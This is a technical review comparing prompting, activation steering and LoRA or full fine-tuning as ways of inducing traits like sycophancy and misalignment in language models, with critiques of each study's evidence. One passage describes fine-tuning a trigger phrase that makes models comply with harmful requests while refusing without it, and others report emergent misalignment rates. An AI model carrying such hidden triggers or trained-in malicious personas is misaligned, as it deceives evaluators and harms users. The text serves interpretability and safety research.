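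The best results also come from base models, before post-training. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24 for the difference of means and from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS. This support is weaker for chat models, which most research on agreeableness and sycophancy uses.

### What a working vector can support

Suppose a steering vector makes a chat model more agreeable and random vectors of the same length don't. By itself, this result supports only part of claim 3, that interventions produce the trait by changing an internal quantity. It shows that changing the residual stream in that direction is enough to raise the trait score, but not which of the quantities the vector changes is responsible, or whether prompting and fine-tuning work through the same one.

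Varied tests support claim 1, that the trait is a stable pattern of behaviour, and prompting could provide this support just as well as steering. Claim 2 says that different interventions change the same quantity, so no single intervention can establish it.

Claim 4 requires the model to use the quantity in ordinary conversations and to keep it separate from related traits. A matrix of effects on other traits, like the one for the 20 values, helps test whether the quantity is separate. Adding a vector doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the quantity, because the model may respond to a change in its activations that never occurs in normal use. To test that, researchers would have to remove the direction from an unsteered model and see whether its replies to everyday complaints became less agreeable.

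## What fine-tuning changes besides the trait

Fine-tuning adds no instruction and no vector, so it avoids the main objections to prompting and steering. But training can change anything that makes the training answers more probable, and a higher trait score doesn't show what changed.

If LoRA makes a model more agreeable, training may have increased a variable the model already had, created a new one, or made many unrelated changes that together raise the agreeableness score. Fine-tuning and prompting can share a cause only if the variable existed before training.

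The arithmetic of LoRA shows how one update could do any of these things. At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. In a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, LoRA then adds

BAx = (A · x) B

where x is the matrix's input. This is a fixed direction, B, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. If A · x were the same at every token, the update would amount to activation steering with the vector B. If A · x were large only when a customer complains, the model would be more agreeable only in disputes. At rank 64, each matrix can add 64 such directions, each with its own condition.

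### Signs that the variable existed before training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. So for a trait as common in human writing as agreeableness, a reasonable first guess is that fine-tuning increases an existing variable.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on a set of test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned the answers would be afterwards. The activations therefore contained some information about the outcome, but not necessarily a trait variable. Activations also reflect the question, and a question about ruling the world is more likely to get a malicious answer than one about dinner. The evidence for a trait variable would be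 stronger if the prediction also worked among questions on one topic.

A newly built variable is harder to detect. Crosscoders learn a common set of features for two models and describe each activation with a limited number of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that most of the features used are ones both models share, so crosscoders rarely select those specific to the fine-tuned model. Its method learns from the difference between the two models' activations and prevents shared features from accounting for that difference. If an older crosscoder finds nothing new in a fine-tuned model, that is weak evidence that training built no new variable.

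### What harmless training changes

Training on harmless data also moves a model's activations, sometimes a long way. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven trait directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained each model on stories that endorsed recklessness in extreme sports. As a matched control, they trained it on safety-conscious stories that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompts.

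After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the reckless stories, 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none after fine-tuning on the safe stories. Yet the safe stories moved the model's activations almost three-quarters as far along the trait directions as the reckless stories did. In Gemma-2-9B, the safe stories moved the activations about 30% as far.

The direction of the shift didn't always distinguish the datasets either. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems and training on bad medical advice shifted the seven traits in nearly the same proportions. A researcher who finds that training on agreeable letters moved a model along its agreeableness direction should therefore check whether training on neutral letters does the same.

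*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies this control more widely. Twelve of its thirteen harmful datasets have a counterpart with the same prompts but harmless answers, and each pair of training runs uses the same settings and random seed. The models trained on the harmless answers scored near zero for misalignment, so the content of the harmful answers caused the misalignment, rather than the prompts or the training procedure.

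### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the trait. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) traced much of this damage under LoRA to particular directions in the weights. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, called singular vectors. After LoRA, some of the most strongly stretched directions resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions" and almost never found any among a matrix's ten most strongly stretched directions after full fine-tuning.

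Fine-tuning can add new directions, called intruders, to a model's weights. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest intruder in each weight matrix to 30% of its size lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. The intruders had caused forgetting but contributed little to what the model had learned, so a new direction in the weights is poor evidence that training built a new trait variable.

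LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it caused more at high learning rates. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) links forgetting to the strength of the update. Layers whose updates exceeded a predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

Forgetting during fine-tuning can distort a trait score. A model may accept a user's false claim because it has lost the fact that contradicts it, and a sycophancy test would count this as flattery. Researchers can check for this by asking the same factual questions without the user's opinion.

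### Training data with a character

Two datasets that both look harmful can change a model in different ways. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 wrote the answers in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic, or "hallucinating", meaning it confidently stated invented facts. For comparison, they used a dataset of incorrect advice without a deliberate character.

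Under a strict definition of malice like the one Wang and colleagues used, fine-tuning on incorrect advice produced almost no malicious answers, while fine-tuning on the evil character produced far more. Incorrect advice also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The evil character hardly affected those scores, so lost ability can't explain the malice.

Su and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could bring out a trained character. They gave the models harmful requests in a framing that suited the character, and counted an answer only if it contained usable harmful content. The original models gave such answers to 0–1% of requests. Models trained to be evil did so for 76–81% of requests, those trained to hallucinate for 72–81%, and those trained to be sycophantic for 45–56%.

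In another experiment, half of the training examples began with a trigger phrase and had in-character answers, while the other half had no trigger and ordinary answers. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models refused 92–97% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a suitable prompt, they complied with 44–95%. Fine-tuning can thus install a trait that doesn't show up in an average over ordinary questions.

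Su and colleagues conclude that character is a latent variable that training shapes and prompts activate. If so, prompting and fine-tuning would act on the same quantity. But fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, and in their test of prompts, Su and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals. Giving the same prompts to models trained on neutral answers would show how much of the increase depended on the character. The high refusal rates without a trigger are evidence against a general loss of refusals, though half of those models' training examples had ordinary answers.

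The internal evidence is inconclusive. Activations moved further along an "evil" direction when the answers were more malicious, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They also measured the activations during the answers rather than before them.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B twice on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original work on emergent misalignment, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

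Models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under either method. The contrast held across four random seeds. The fully fine-tuned models often replied in code, which left fewer chances for malicious prose. Drake and Eberstadt therefore also used prompts that made a related coding model reply mostly in prose, and at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

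They also calculated a "persona direction", the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. A classifier could already read this direction in the base model, before post-training. They compared it with each fine-tuned model's drift, the average change in activations over a fixed set of texts:

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of drift with persona direction |
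|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Misalignment fell as the LoRA rank rose. Full fine-tuning moved the model the opposite way from LoRA along the persona direction, so it isn't simply LoRA with a very high rank. The LoRA misalignment rates come from single runs, and the rate at rank 32 is higher than in the main comparison.

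Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model against the persona direction nearly as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did (an average cosine of −0.065, compared with −0.073). The reversal is therefore a side effect of full fine-tuning in this setting and can't explain the specific effects of insecure code. Only the positive movement under LoRA depended on the data.

The persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the drift's squared length at rank 1 and 1% under full fine-tuning (the share is the square of the cosine). Drake and Eberstadt also compared the drift with a second direction, which runs from the base model to its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version moved it back towards the base model, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 for both methods and both kinds of code, so this direction accounts for more than half of the squared length. The lack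 of chat formatting in the training text may have contributed. The fully fine-tuned models moved back as far as the others but were hardly ever misaligned, so a loss of post-training can't by itself explain emergent misalignment.

### Testing the persona direction as a cause

To test whether the persona direction produced the misaligned answers, which cosine similarity can't show, Drake and Eberstadt added the direction from one model to a sister model that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning on insecure code. The sister model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, averaged over three seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. They left out a fourth seed because its source model gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to calculate a direction.

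The effect is small, but the misaligned answers covered all eight questions, so adding the direction is enough to cause some broad misalignment. However, this transplant is a form of activation steering, so it doesn't show how LoRA worked.

Removing the direction from a fine-tuned model is a better test of how fine-tuning worked. Full fine-tuning on insecure code had produced almost no misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt used a model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Projecting out that model's own persona direction in a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while projecting out a random direction left them at about 22%. Roughly half of the misalignment depended on the persona direction in those layers. Projecting out the persona direction from insecure-code training didn't have this effect, so the two datasets did not produce misalignment through exactly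 the same direction.

Intervening during training gave a very different result. Steering the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 away from its persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on the medical data raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. The increase appeared with all three seeds. Steering with random directions gave 16–19% misalignment.

Compensation can explain this. Suppose the model fits the bad medical advice best when a persona variable is at 5. If the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to raise the variable to 9 for it to end up at 5. When the subtraction stops, the variable is left at 9. Because random directions had no such effect, the result is good evidence that fitting the medical data involved the persona direction.

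Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result with insecure code. They projected out the persona direction while training a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA, then tested it without the projection. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. They conclude that removing the direction helps when the training data are only covertly harmful, as insecure code is, and can backfire when the harm is overt. But the two experiments also differed in model size, training method and how they opposed the direction. The other experiment used a fixed subtraction, which a model can cancel by raising the variable, whereas projection removes the variable however high it rises. The projection result also comes from a single run.

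Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the persona direction while training it on code, and this produced no more misalignment than the random control. They infer that broad misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. But we would expect the same result if the model were compensating, because adding the direction from outside removes the need to learn it.

### Distance and capacity

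Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, while insecure code produced almost none. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on how far the training task is from broad misalignment and how freely the method can change the weights.

On this account, insecure code is only distantly related to broad misalignment. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a narrow habit of writing such code. Low-rank LoRA has less freedom, so it uses the existing persona, which helps somewhat with the task. Bad medical advice is more closely related, and learning it produces broad misalignment under either method. If this is right, training on the same insecure code amplifies an existing variable under LoRA but builds a new mechanism under full fine-tuning.

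Before fine-tuning, steering the model's activations towards the persona made insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, steering made almost no difference to insecure code, which is some evidence that the persona was no longer necessary for predicting it. But before fine-tuning, steering also helped with secure code, about 70% as much, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code.

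Drake and Eberstadt compared four datasets under full fine-tuning. A judge rated how explicitly harmful each was, and they measured how much the persona direction still affected the training loss at the end:

| Training data | Explicit harm (rating) | Effect of persona direction on loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
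| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

Ranking the datasets by the effect on the loss gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment, while ranking them by explicit harm does not. But with only four datasets, a random order would match 1 time in 24. The effect was also measured after training, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome.

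Distance is the weakest part of Drake and Eberstadt's account. Their direct measure of it barely separates medical advice from code, and they describe distance as proposed rather than measured. This matters because full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. They suggest that code may be closer to misalignment in that model, but without a reliable measure of distance, the same reply could explain away any contrary result. Low rank wasn't sufficient for misalignment either, because LoRA produced hardly any at any rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

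The main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning used four seeds, but the comparisons of ranks and datasets used single runs. Almost all the results come from one model family. The one model tested outside that family, Gemma-2-27B, learned to write more insecure code but showed only a borderline increase in misalignment.

### Results from other models and traits

Nghiem and colleagues found the opposite relation between rank and misalignment. Averaged over four models and three datasets, misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning on two other datasets, one of misleading professional advice and one of risky financial advice, produced misalignment rates of 17–37%. These results only partly conflict with the distance account, because it predicts that full fine-tuning on overtly harmful advice will misalign a model. But they show that low-rank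 LoRA isn't generally the riskier method.

In the same study, full fine-tuning and LoRA shifted the seven traits in very similar proportions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 on the harmful data. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the comparison reduces thousands of activation values to seven, and harmless data produced a similar pattern in some of the models.

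Another way to compare methods is to measure how far a trait spreads beyond its training topic. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and tested them on others. They converted each rate of unsafe answers to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the rate on a new topic rose roughly in a straight line with the rate on the training topic. A steeper line means the trait spreads more readily. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes under LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13.

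The choice of layers mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. Two models could therefore be equally unsafe on medical questions but differ on other topics, so researchers can't distinguish a broad trait from a narrow habit by measuring it only on the training topic.

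Steering didn't reproduce this pattern. Vectors built from a fine-tuned model's activations worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This is some evidence that steering and fine-tuning spread the trait in different ways, but the slopes were noisy because steering early or late layers produced few unsafe answers.

Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, so findings about malice may not apply to other traits.

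### Weight arithmetic

Researchers can also treat fine-tuning as a kind of steering vector for weights. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and add the difference back at a chosen strength:

W + sΔW

Here ΔW is the difference, and s scales it as α scales the vector in activation steering. Researchers can therefore vary the strength of fine-tuning continuously. They can also add together the differences from several training runs.

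In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) compared weight arithmetic with activation steering on three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language). They requested the styles singly and in combination from three models, and used classifiers to check whether each requested style appeared. Weight arithmetic succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 27% for the usual difference-of-means steering vector and 13–30% for four other steering methods. The setup favoured weight arithmetic, which changed every layer, while steering changed only one.

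Kunda and colleagues also turned the weight change into a steering vector. They calculated how the activations at one layer begin to change as s rises from zero, and averaged over many prompts:

v = mean(∂h/∂s at s = 0)

Adding this vector at a single layer succeeded 43% of the time, so a fixed vector can reproduce part of what fine-tuning did. It worked much better than ordinary steering with the difference of means on a Qwen model (55% against 25%), but only slightly better on a Gemma model (32% against 26%).

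The remaining gap between 43% and 78% could come from the layers that weren't steered. It could also come from changes that depend on the input, as in the rank-1 formula, which no fixed vector can reproduce. It's also unclear whether agreeableness or sycophancy would behave like bullet points. And because the new vector comes from the fine-tuned weights, its success wouldn't independently confirm the fine-tuning results.

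## How far the three methods are independent

Kunda and colleagues' steering vector depended on fine-tuned weights, and most comparisons of the three methods have a milder version of this problem. Researchers often extract the steering vector from a prompted model, fine-tune on answers that a prompted model wrote, and use the same judge to score all three methods. If the prompt changes something besides the trait, the vector and the training data probably carry that change too.

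The methods may also be related mathematically. Several results from 2025 and 2026 describe prompting, steering and fine-tuning as versions of one operation. If they are, success with all three might provide little more evidence than success with one, even when researchers take their materials from different sources.

### Shared materials

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering modules on text from prompted models. For each trait, they paired each of 20 questions with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answered each pair ten times, which gave 1,000 answers for each kind of instruction. One judge model removed answers that didn't follow the instruction, and another removed incoherent ones. The first judge's score also determined how strongly the module should steer on each training answer. The same two judges then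 rated the steered model's answers to new questions.

This is sensible if the aim is effective steering, but if the aim is to gather evidence about a trait, it lets one judge's preferences affect the result three times. Suppose half of the prompted answers contain a compliment, and the judge accepts 90% of those but only 45% of the others. Two-thirds of the accepted answers then contain a compliment, so the training data are more biased towards compliments than the prompted answers.

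The comparison on Gemma-2-2B also shared materials. The steering vector and LoRA used the same high-trait answers, and one classifier scored all three methods.

The three methods cannot be fully independent, because their results for agreeableness are comparable only if all three target the same trait. But researchers can use the same definition of the trait with different text for each method.

### An example with trait and style

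Suppose that a model's activations have two numbers. The first is the trait, here how far the model will go to accommodate a customer. The second is style, or how much it thanks and compliments people. Both are normally 1, and an agreeable prompt raises the trait to 3 and style to 5. The judge mistakes compliments for agreeableness, so its score is

S = 0.3 + 0.1 × style

The steering vector, (2, 4), is the difference between the prompted and ordinary activations, and the researcher adds it at a strength of 0.75. For fine-tuning, the researcher uses the prompted answers that the judge rated highest, which contain even more compliments than the rest.

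| | Trait | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Prompt | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Steering | 2.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |

All three methods raise the score and strengthen the trait. If the prompt had changed only style, the vector would be (0, 4) and the trait would stay at 1 in every row, but the scores would be exactly the same. The internal variable the methods shared would then be style. Because the scores are the same in both cases, the agreement between methods has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the trait.

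Collecting more prompted answers wouldn't help, because the difference in style is part of the average. The researcher could instead build the vector from pairs of letters written by human staff, with the same number of compliments in both letters of a pair. That vector might be (2, 0). At a strength of 1 it would raise the trait to 3 and leave the score at 0.4. A researcher who trusted this judge would discard the vector that changes only the trait and keep the one that mostly changes style.

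### One equation for steering and fine-tuning

Different materials would remove this kind of dependence, but the methods might still work in the same way. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the linear steps that make up much of a transformer. Such a step takes a vector h and computes

h′ = Wh + b

where W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Steering the output adds αv to it:

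h′ = Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

Steering is thus the same as changing the bias. LoRA changes the matrix instead:

h′ = (W + αBA)h + b

Here α scales the weight change. Fine-tuning all the weights of the step can change both W and b. In every case the change in the output has the form

Δh = α(ΔW h + Δb)

where ΔW is zero for steering and Δb is zero for LoRA.

A steering vector of (0, 4) adds the same amount to every token's activations, while the effect of a LoRA update depends on the input. For example, if the update's matrix BA turns the input (h₁, h₂) into (0, 2h₁), it adds (0, 4) for a token whose input is (2, 0) and nothing for a token whose input is (0, 3).

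The equation correctly describes where in the computation the methods act, but not which variables they change. A random vector fits it as well as an agreeableness vector does, and so does a LoRA update that teaches the model French, so fitting the equation doesn't show that a method changes a trait.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues also found that the methods respond similarly to increasing strength. They paired each question with two fixed answers, A₊, which shows the target trait or concept, and A₋, which shows its opposite. As in the fixed-answer control for prompts, preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. They also calculated

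utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Utility is meant to measure whether the model is still doing the task, whichever answer it favours. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If an intervention changes them to 0.2 and 0.02, preference rises to 2.30 and utility falls to −1.27. The model now favours A₊ more strongly but is less likely to give either answer. Utility is an imperfect measure for open-ended questions because it counts every other answer as a failure, including good ones.

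They tested steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of a single weight matrix on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The targets were psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. With all three methods, preference rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased in either direction.

Their explanation is that ordinary activations lie in or near a thin region of the space of possible activations. A small push along the right direction changes the preference. A large push takes the activations out of this region, where the later layers can't process them reliably. They describe the loss with a factor D(α), which falls as the activations move away from the region, and fit

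preference = (kα + c) D(α) + d

Utility has the same form without the kα term. The curves fit well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, because D has three on each side of zero. With that many, a good fit to a smooth curve isn't surprising. The study also had no matched control. A random direction would probably reduce utility in much the same way.

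An almost useless vector can follow the same kind of curve as a very effective one, so the common curve implies little. On Gemma, the usual difference-of-means vector for psychopathy fitted the preference curve with an R² of 0.97. But accuracy on the test questions was 53% with this vector, compared with 50% without intervention and 97–99% with vectors optimised by training.

The methods also differed when Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to the training questions and used them to predict preference on new ones. On AxBench, R² was 0.65 to 0.80 for steering vectors, −0.56 to 0.74 for LoRA, and −12.03 to −1.16 for ordinary fine-tuning. (A negative R² means the curve did worse than predicting the average.) Each concept had only eight test questions, and the predictions for one steering vector failed in the same way on psychopathy. Still, we would expect this difference from the equation,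 because the effect of a weight change depends on the input.

All three methods used the same examples and acted at the same layer. This makes the comparison fair but a poor test of whether independent methods agree.

### Prompts as weight updates

Prompting changes neither W nor b in the equation, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that its effect on a given token is the same as that of a particular weight change.

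In each layer, a small network called the MLP follows attention and processes each position separately. The prompt can affect the MLP only by changing what attention passes to it. Let a be the attention output without the prompt and a + δ the output with it. If W is the first weight matrix of the MLP, the aim is to find a change ΔW that makes up for the missing prompt:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. One solution is

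ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row. Multiplying this by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The matrix has rank 1, like the simplest LoRA update, and is the smallest change that works.

For example, let W leave its input unchanged, and suppose the prompt changes a from (2, 0) to (2, 4). Then δ is (0, 4), and the formula gives the matrix that turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, 2h₁), the same one as in the LoRA example. Without the prompt, the new weights turn (2, 0) into (2, 4). But if the next token has activations (1, 1) and the prompt would also shift them by (0, 4), the same matrix shifts them by only (0, 2). Matching the prompt's effect on this token therefore requires a different update.

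Real layers also have a direct path that carries the attention output past the MLP. To account for this path, Dherin and colleagues add δ to the MLP's output, as a researcher would add a steering vector. So at each token, a prompt is equivalent to a small weight change plus a steering vector.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs that current models use. They adjust the first layer's weights so that its output matches the prompted model's, then do the same for each later layer in turn. They tested this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt requesting a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. When they used high numerical precision and recalculated the weights for each token, the updated model, without the request in its input, produced the same token as the prompted model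 at every step.

This doesn't conflict with the proof that steering almost never produces the same state as any prompt, because that proof assumes fixed weights. Here the researcher keeps the prompt fixed and looks for weights that produce the same state as steering.

The theorem alone is not evidence of a shared trait variable. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, which has no traits. "Be agreeable" and "Be cruel" each have an equivalent weight update. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other updates would also work, and that the equivalence doesn't mean the model actually computes this way.

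A closer link between prompting and fine-tuning would require the two weight changes to be similar. Dherin and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that predicts the values of linear functions. They fine-tuned it on the same examples they gave it in a prompt, and the resulting weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes equivalent to the prompt. The same may not be true of agreeableness in a large model.

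### How much of a prompt a fixed update can reproduce

Since ordinary steering and fine-tuning don't recalculate anything for each token, they are comparable to a prompt only if one fixed update can replace the many token-specific ones. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the fixed update with the smallest squared error. For the vector part, the answer is the mean:

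v = mean(a with the prompt − a without the prompt)

This is essentially the usual way to compute a steering vector. It also means that, in the example of trait and style, if a prompt shifts the two by (2, 4) on average, the best fixed vector is exactly (2, 4).

Mazzawi and colleagues applied the fixed vector together with a fixed weight change to Gemma 3 1B:

| Task | With the prompt | With the fixed update |
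|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words into English | 97% | 93% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79% | 48% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |

On the last task, accuracy with the update fell to 43% when the questions were worded differently. The task closest to a trait was removing toxic language. Both methods left about 6–7% of the sentences toxic, but the fixed update preserved the meaning less well. A fixed update can therefore reproduce much of what some prompts do, but the effect of other prompts depends too much on the text that follows for a fixed update to reproduce.

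### Examples and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow and colleagues give an account of how prompting and steering combine. They treat the model as if it were deciding between two hypotheses, that it should answer in character and that it shouldn't. By Bayes' rule, each example of an in-character answer adds evidence for the first hypothesis, though with diminishing returns. They also assume that the model represents the persona along a direction in its activations. Adding that direction then shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the text, so they describe steering as a change in the model's prior belief. The two effects add up:

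log odds of an in-character answer = c + kα + gNᵖ

Here c is the log odds without steering or examples, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The numbers k and g are the sizes of the two effects, and p, which is less than 1, produces the diminishing returns.

Suppose c = −4, k = 2, g = 1 and p = 0.5. Without examples or steering, the probability of an in-character answer is 1.8%. Four examples raise it to 12%, and so does steering at a strength of 1. Together they raise it to 50%, far more than the sum of the separate increases, because the effects add in log odds, not in probability. Without steering, reaching 50% would take 16 examples.

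On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five personas. The correlation was the same for Qwen2.5-7B and a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Bigelow and colleagues could also predict how many examples would bring the probability to 50% at a given steering strength. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because most of the strengths they left out lay between ones they had used, and they fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. The formula fails at high strengths, where the probability moves towards 50% however many examples the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

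The formula works well at moderate strengths, but it doesn't show that examples and steering change the same variable. If there is one variable z, then

z = kα + gNᵖ and log odds = c + z

If there are two, then

z₁ = kα, z₂ = gNᵖ and log odds = c + z₁ + z₂

Both versions predict the same probability for every combination of strength and examples, so even a correlation of 1 couldn't distinguish them. Additive effects are common in transformers because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, and the log odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between two output scores. Additivity could even suggest separate routes, since routes that meet only at the output have little chance to interfere with each other.

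The test rules out the simplest way that examples and steering could work by separate routes. The in-character answer was "No" for half of the statements, so the two methods can't both have worked by making "Yes" more likely. Each must have affected something that the model then combined with the content of the statement. This could be a single persona variable that both methods affect, or a separate one for each.

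In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues used examples with swapped labels to teach the model new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The same formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, even though swapping labels doesn't involve a personality trait. The formula seems to describe how examples and steering combine in general, so its success with personas is weak evidence about any particular trait.

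They also extracted steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. A single example sharply changed the vector's direction, and at equal length the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original. We wouldn't expect this if the persona were one fixed direction and the vectors captured only that direction. But examples change many other things in the activations, so the persona variable may have stayed the same.

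### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes activations at each token. They had a model write an answer under a prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering shifts them equally at every token. The prompt's largest changes came at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could have become more or less sycophantic.

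They therefore built a steering method whose strength depends on the token:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + u) · v

Training sets the vector v, the weights w and the number u so that the steered activations come as close as possible to the prompted ones. Apart from u and the cut-off at zero, the steering formula is the same as the rank-1 LoRA formula, so this method of imitating prompts by steering resembles fine-tuning.

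The table gives average scores for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas on a scale from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength so that the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. They trained every steering method in the table except the difference of means to imitate prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 29 | 30 | 35 |
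| Equal strength, one layer | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 67 | 75 | 61 |
| Equal strength, all layers | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| Prompt | 92 | 96 | 72 |

Varying the steering strength by token helped on all three models when steering a single layer, but made little difference when steering every layer. The strength has to vary by token to imitate a prompt's activations at one layer, but a model can evidently produce the same behaviour with uniform strength. Later layers seem to redistribute the effect of uniform steering towards the tokens that a prompt would have affected most.

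Steering at all layers with varying strength imitated prompting very closely. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the steered activations for sycophancy were closer to the prompted ones than those from a differently worded prompt for the same trait. This shows that steering can reproduce most of what such a prompt does, including any changes in style. But the agreement isn't independent evidence, because the researchers trained the steering method to match prompting. Steering at a single layer, the more common approach, left the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. They became more similar only in later layers.

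Several kinds of formatting instruction were harder to imitate. Training barely reduced the difference from the prompted activations, which suggests that one direction per layer wasn't enough. A program, rather than a judge model, checked whether the answers followed the instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting succeeded 86% of the time and the best steering method 72%. Part of the gap arose because some instructions included a number, such as how many sections to write, which the steering methods couldn't represent.

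### Same form, different content

Prompting, steering and fine-tuning are less independent because they all change what one layer passes to the next, and the later layers then turn that change into text. If those layers turn any moderate push towards friendliness into compliments, all three methods will produce compliments, even with separate training data and judges. A strong push can also make the text incoherent, whether it comes from a steering vector or a weight change, so steering and fine-tuning can fail for the same reason.

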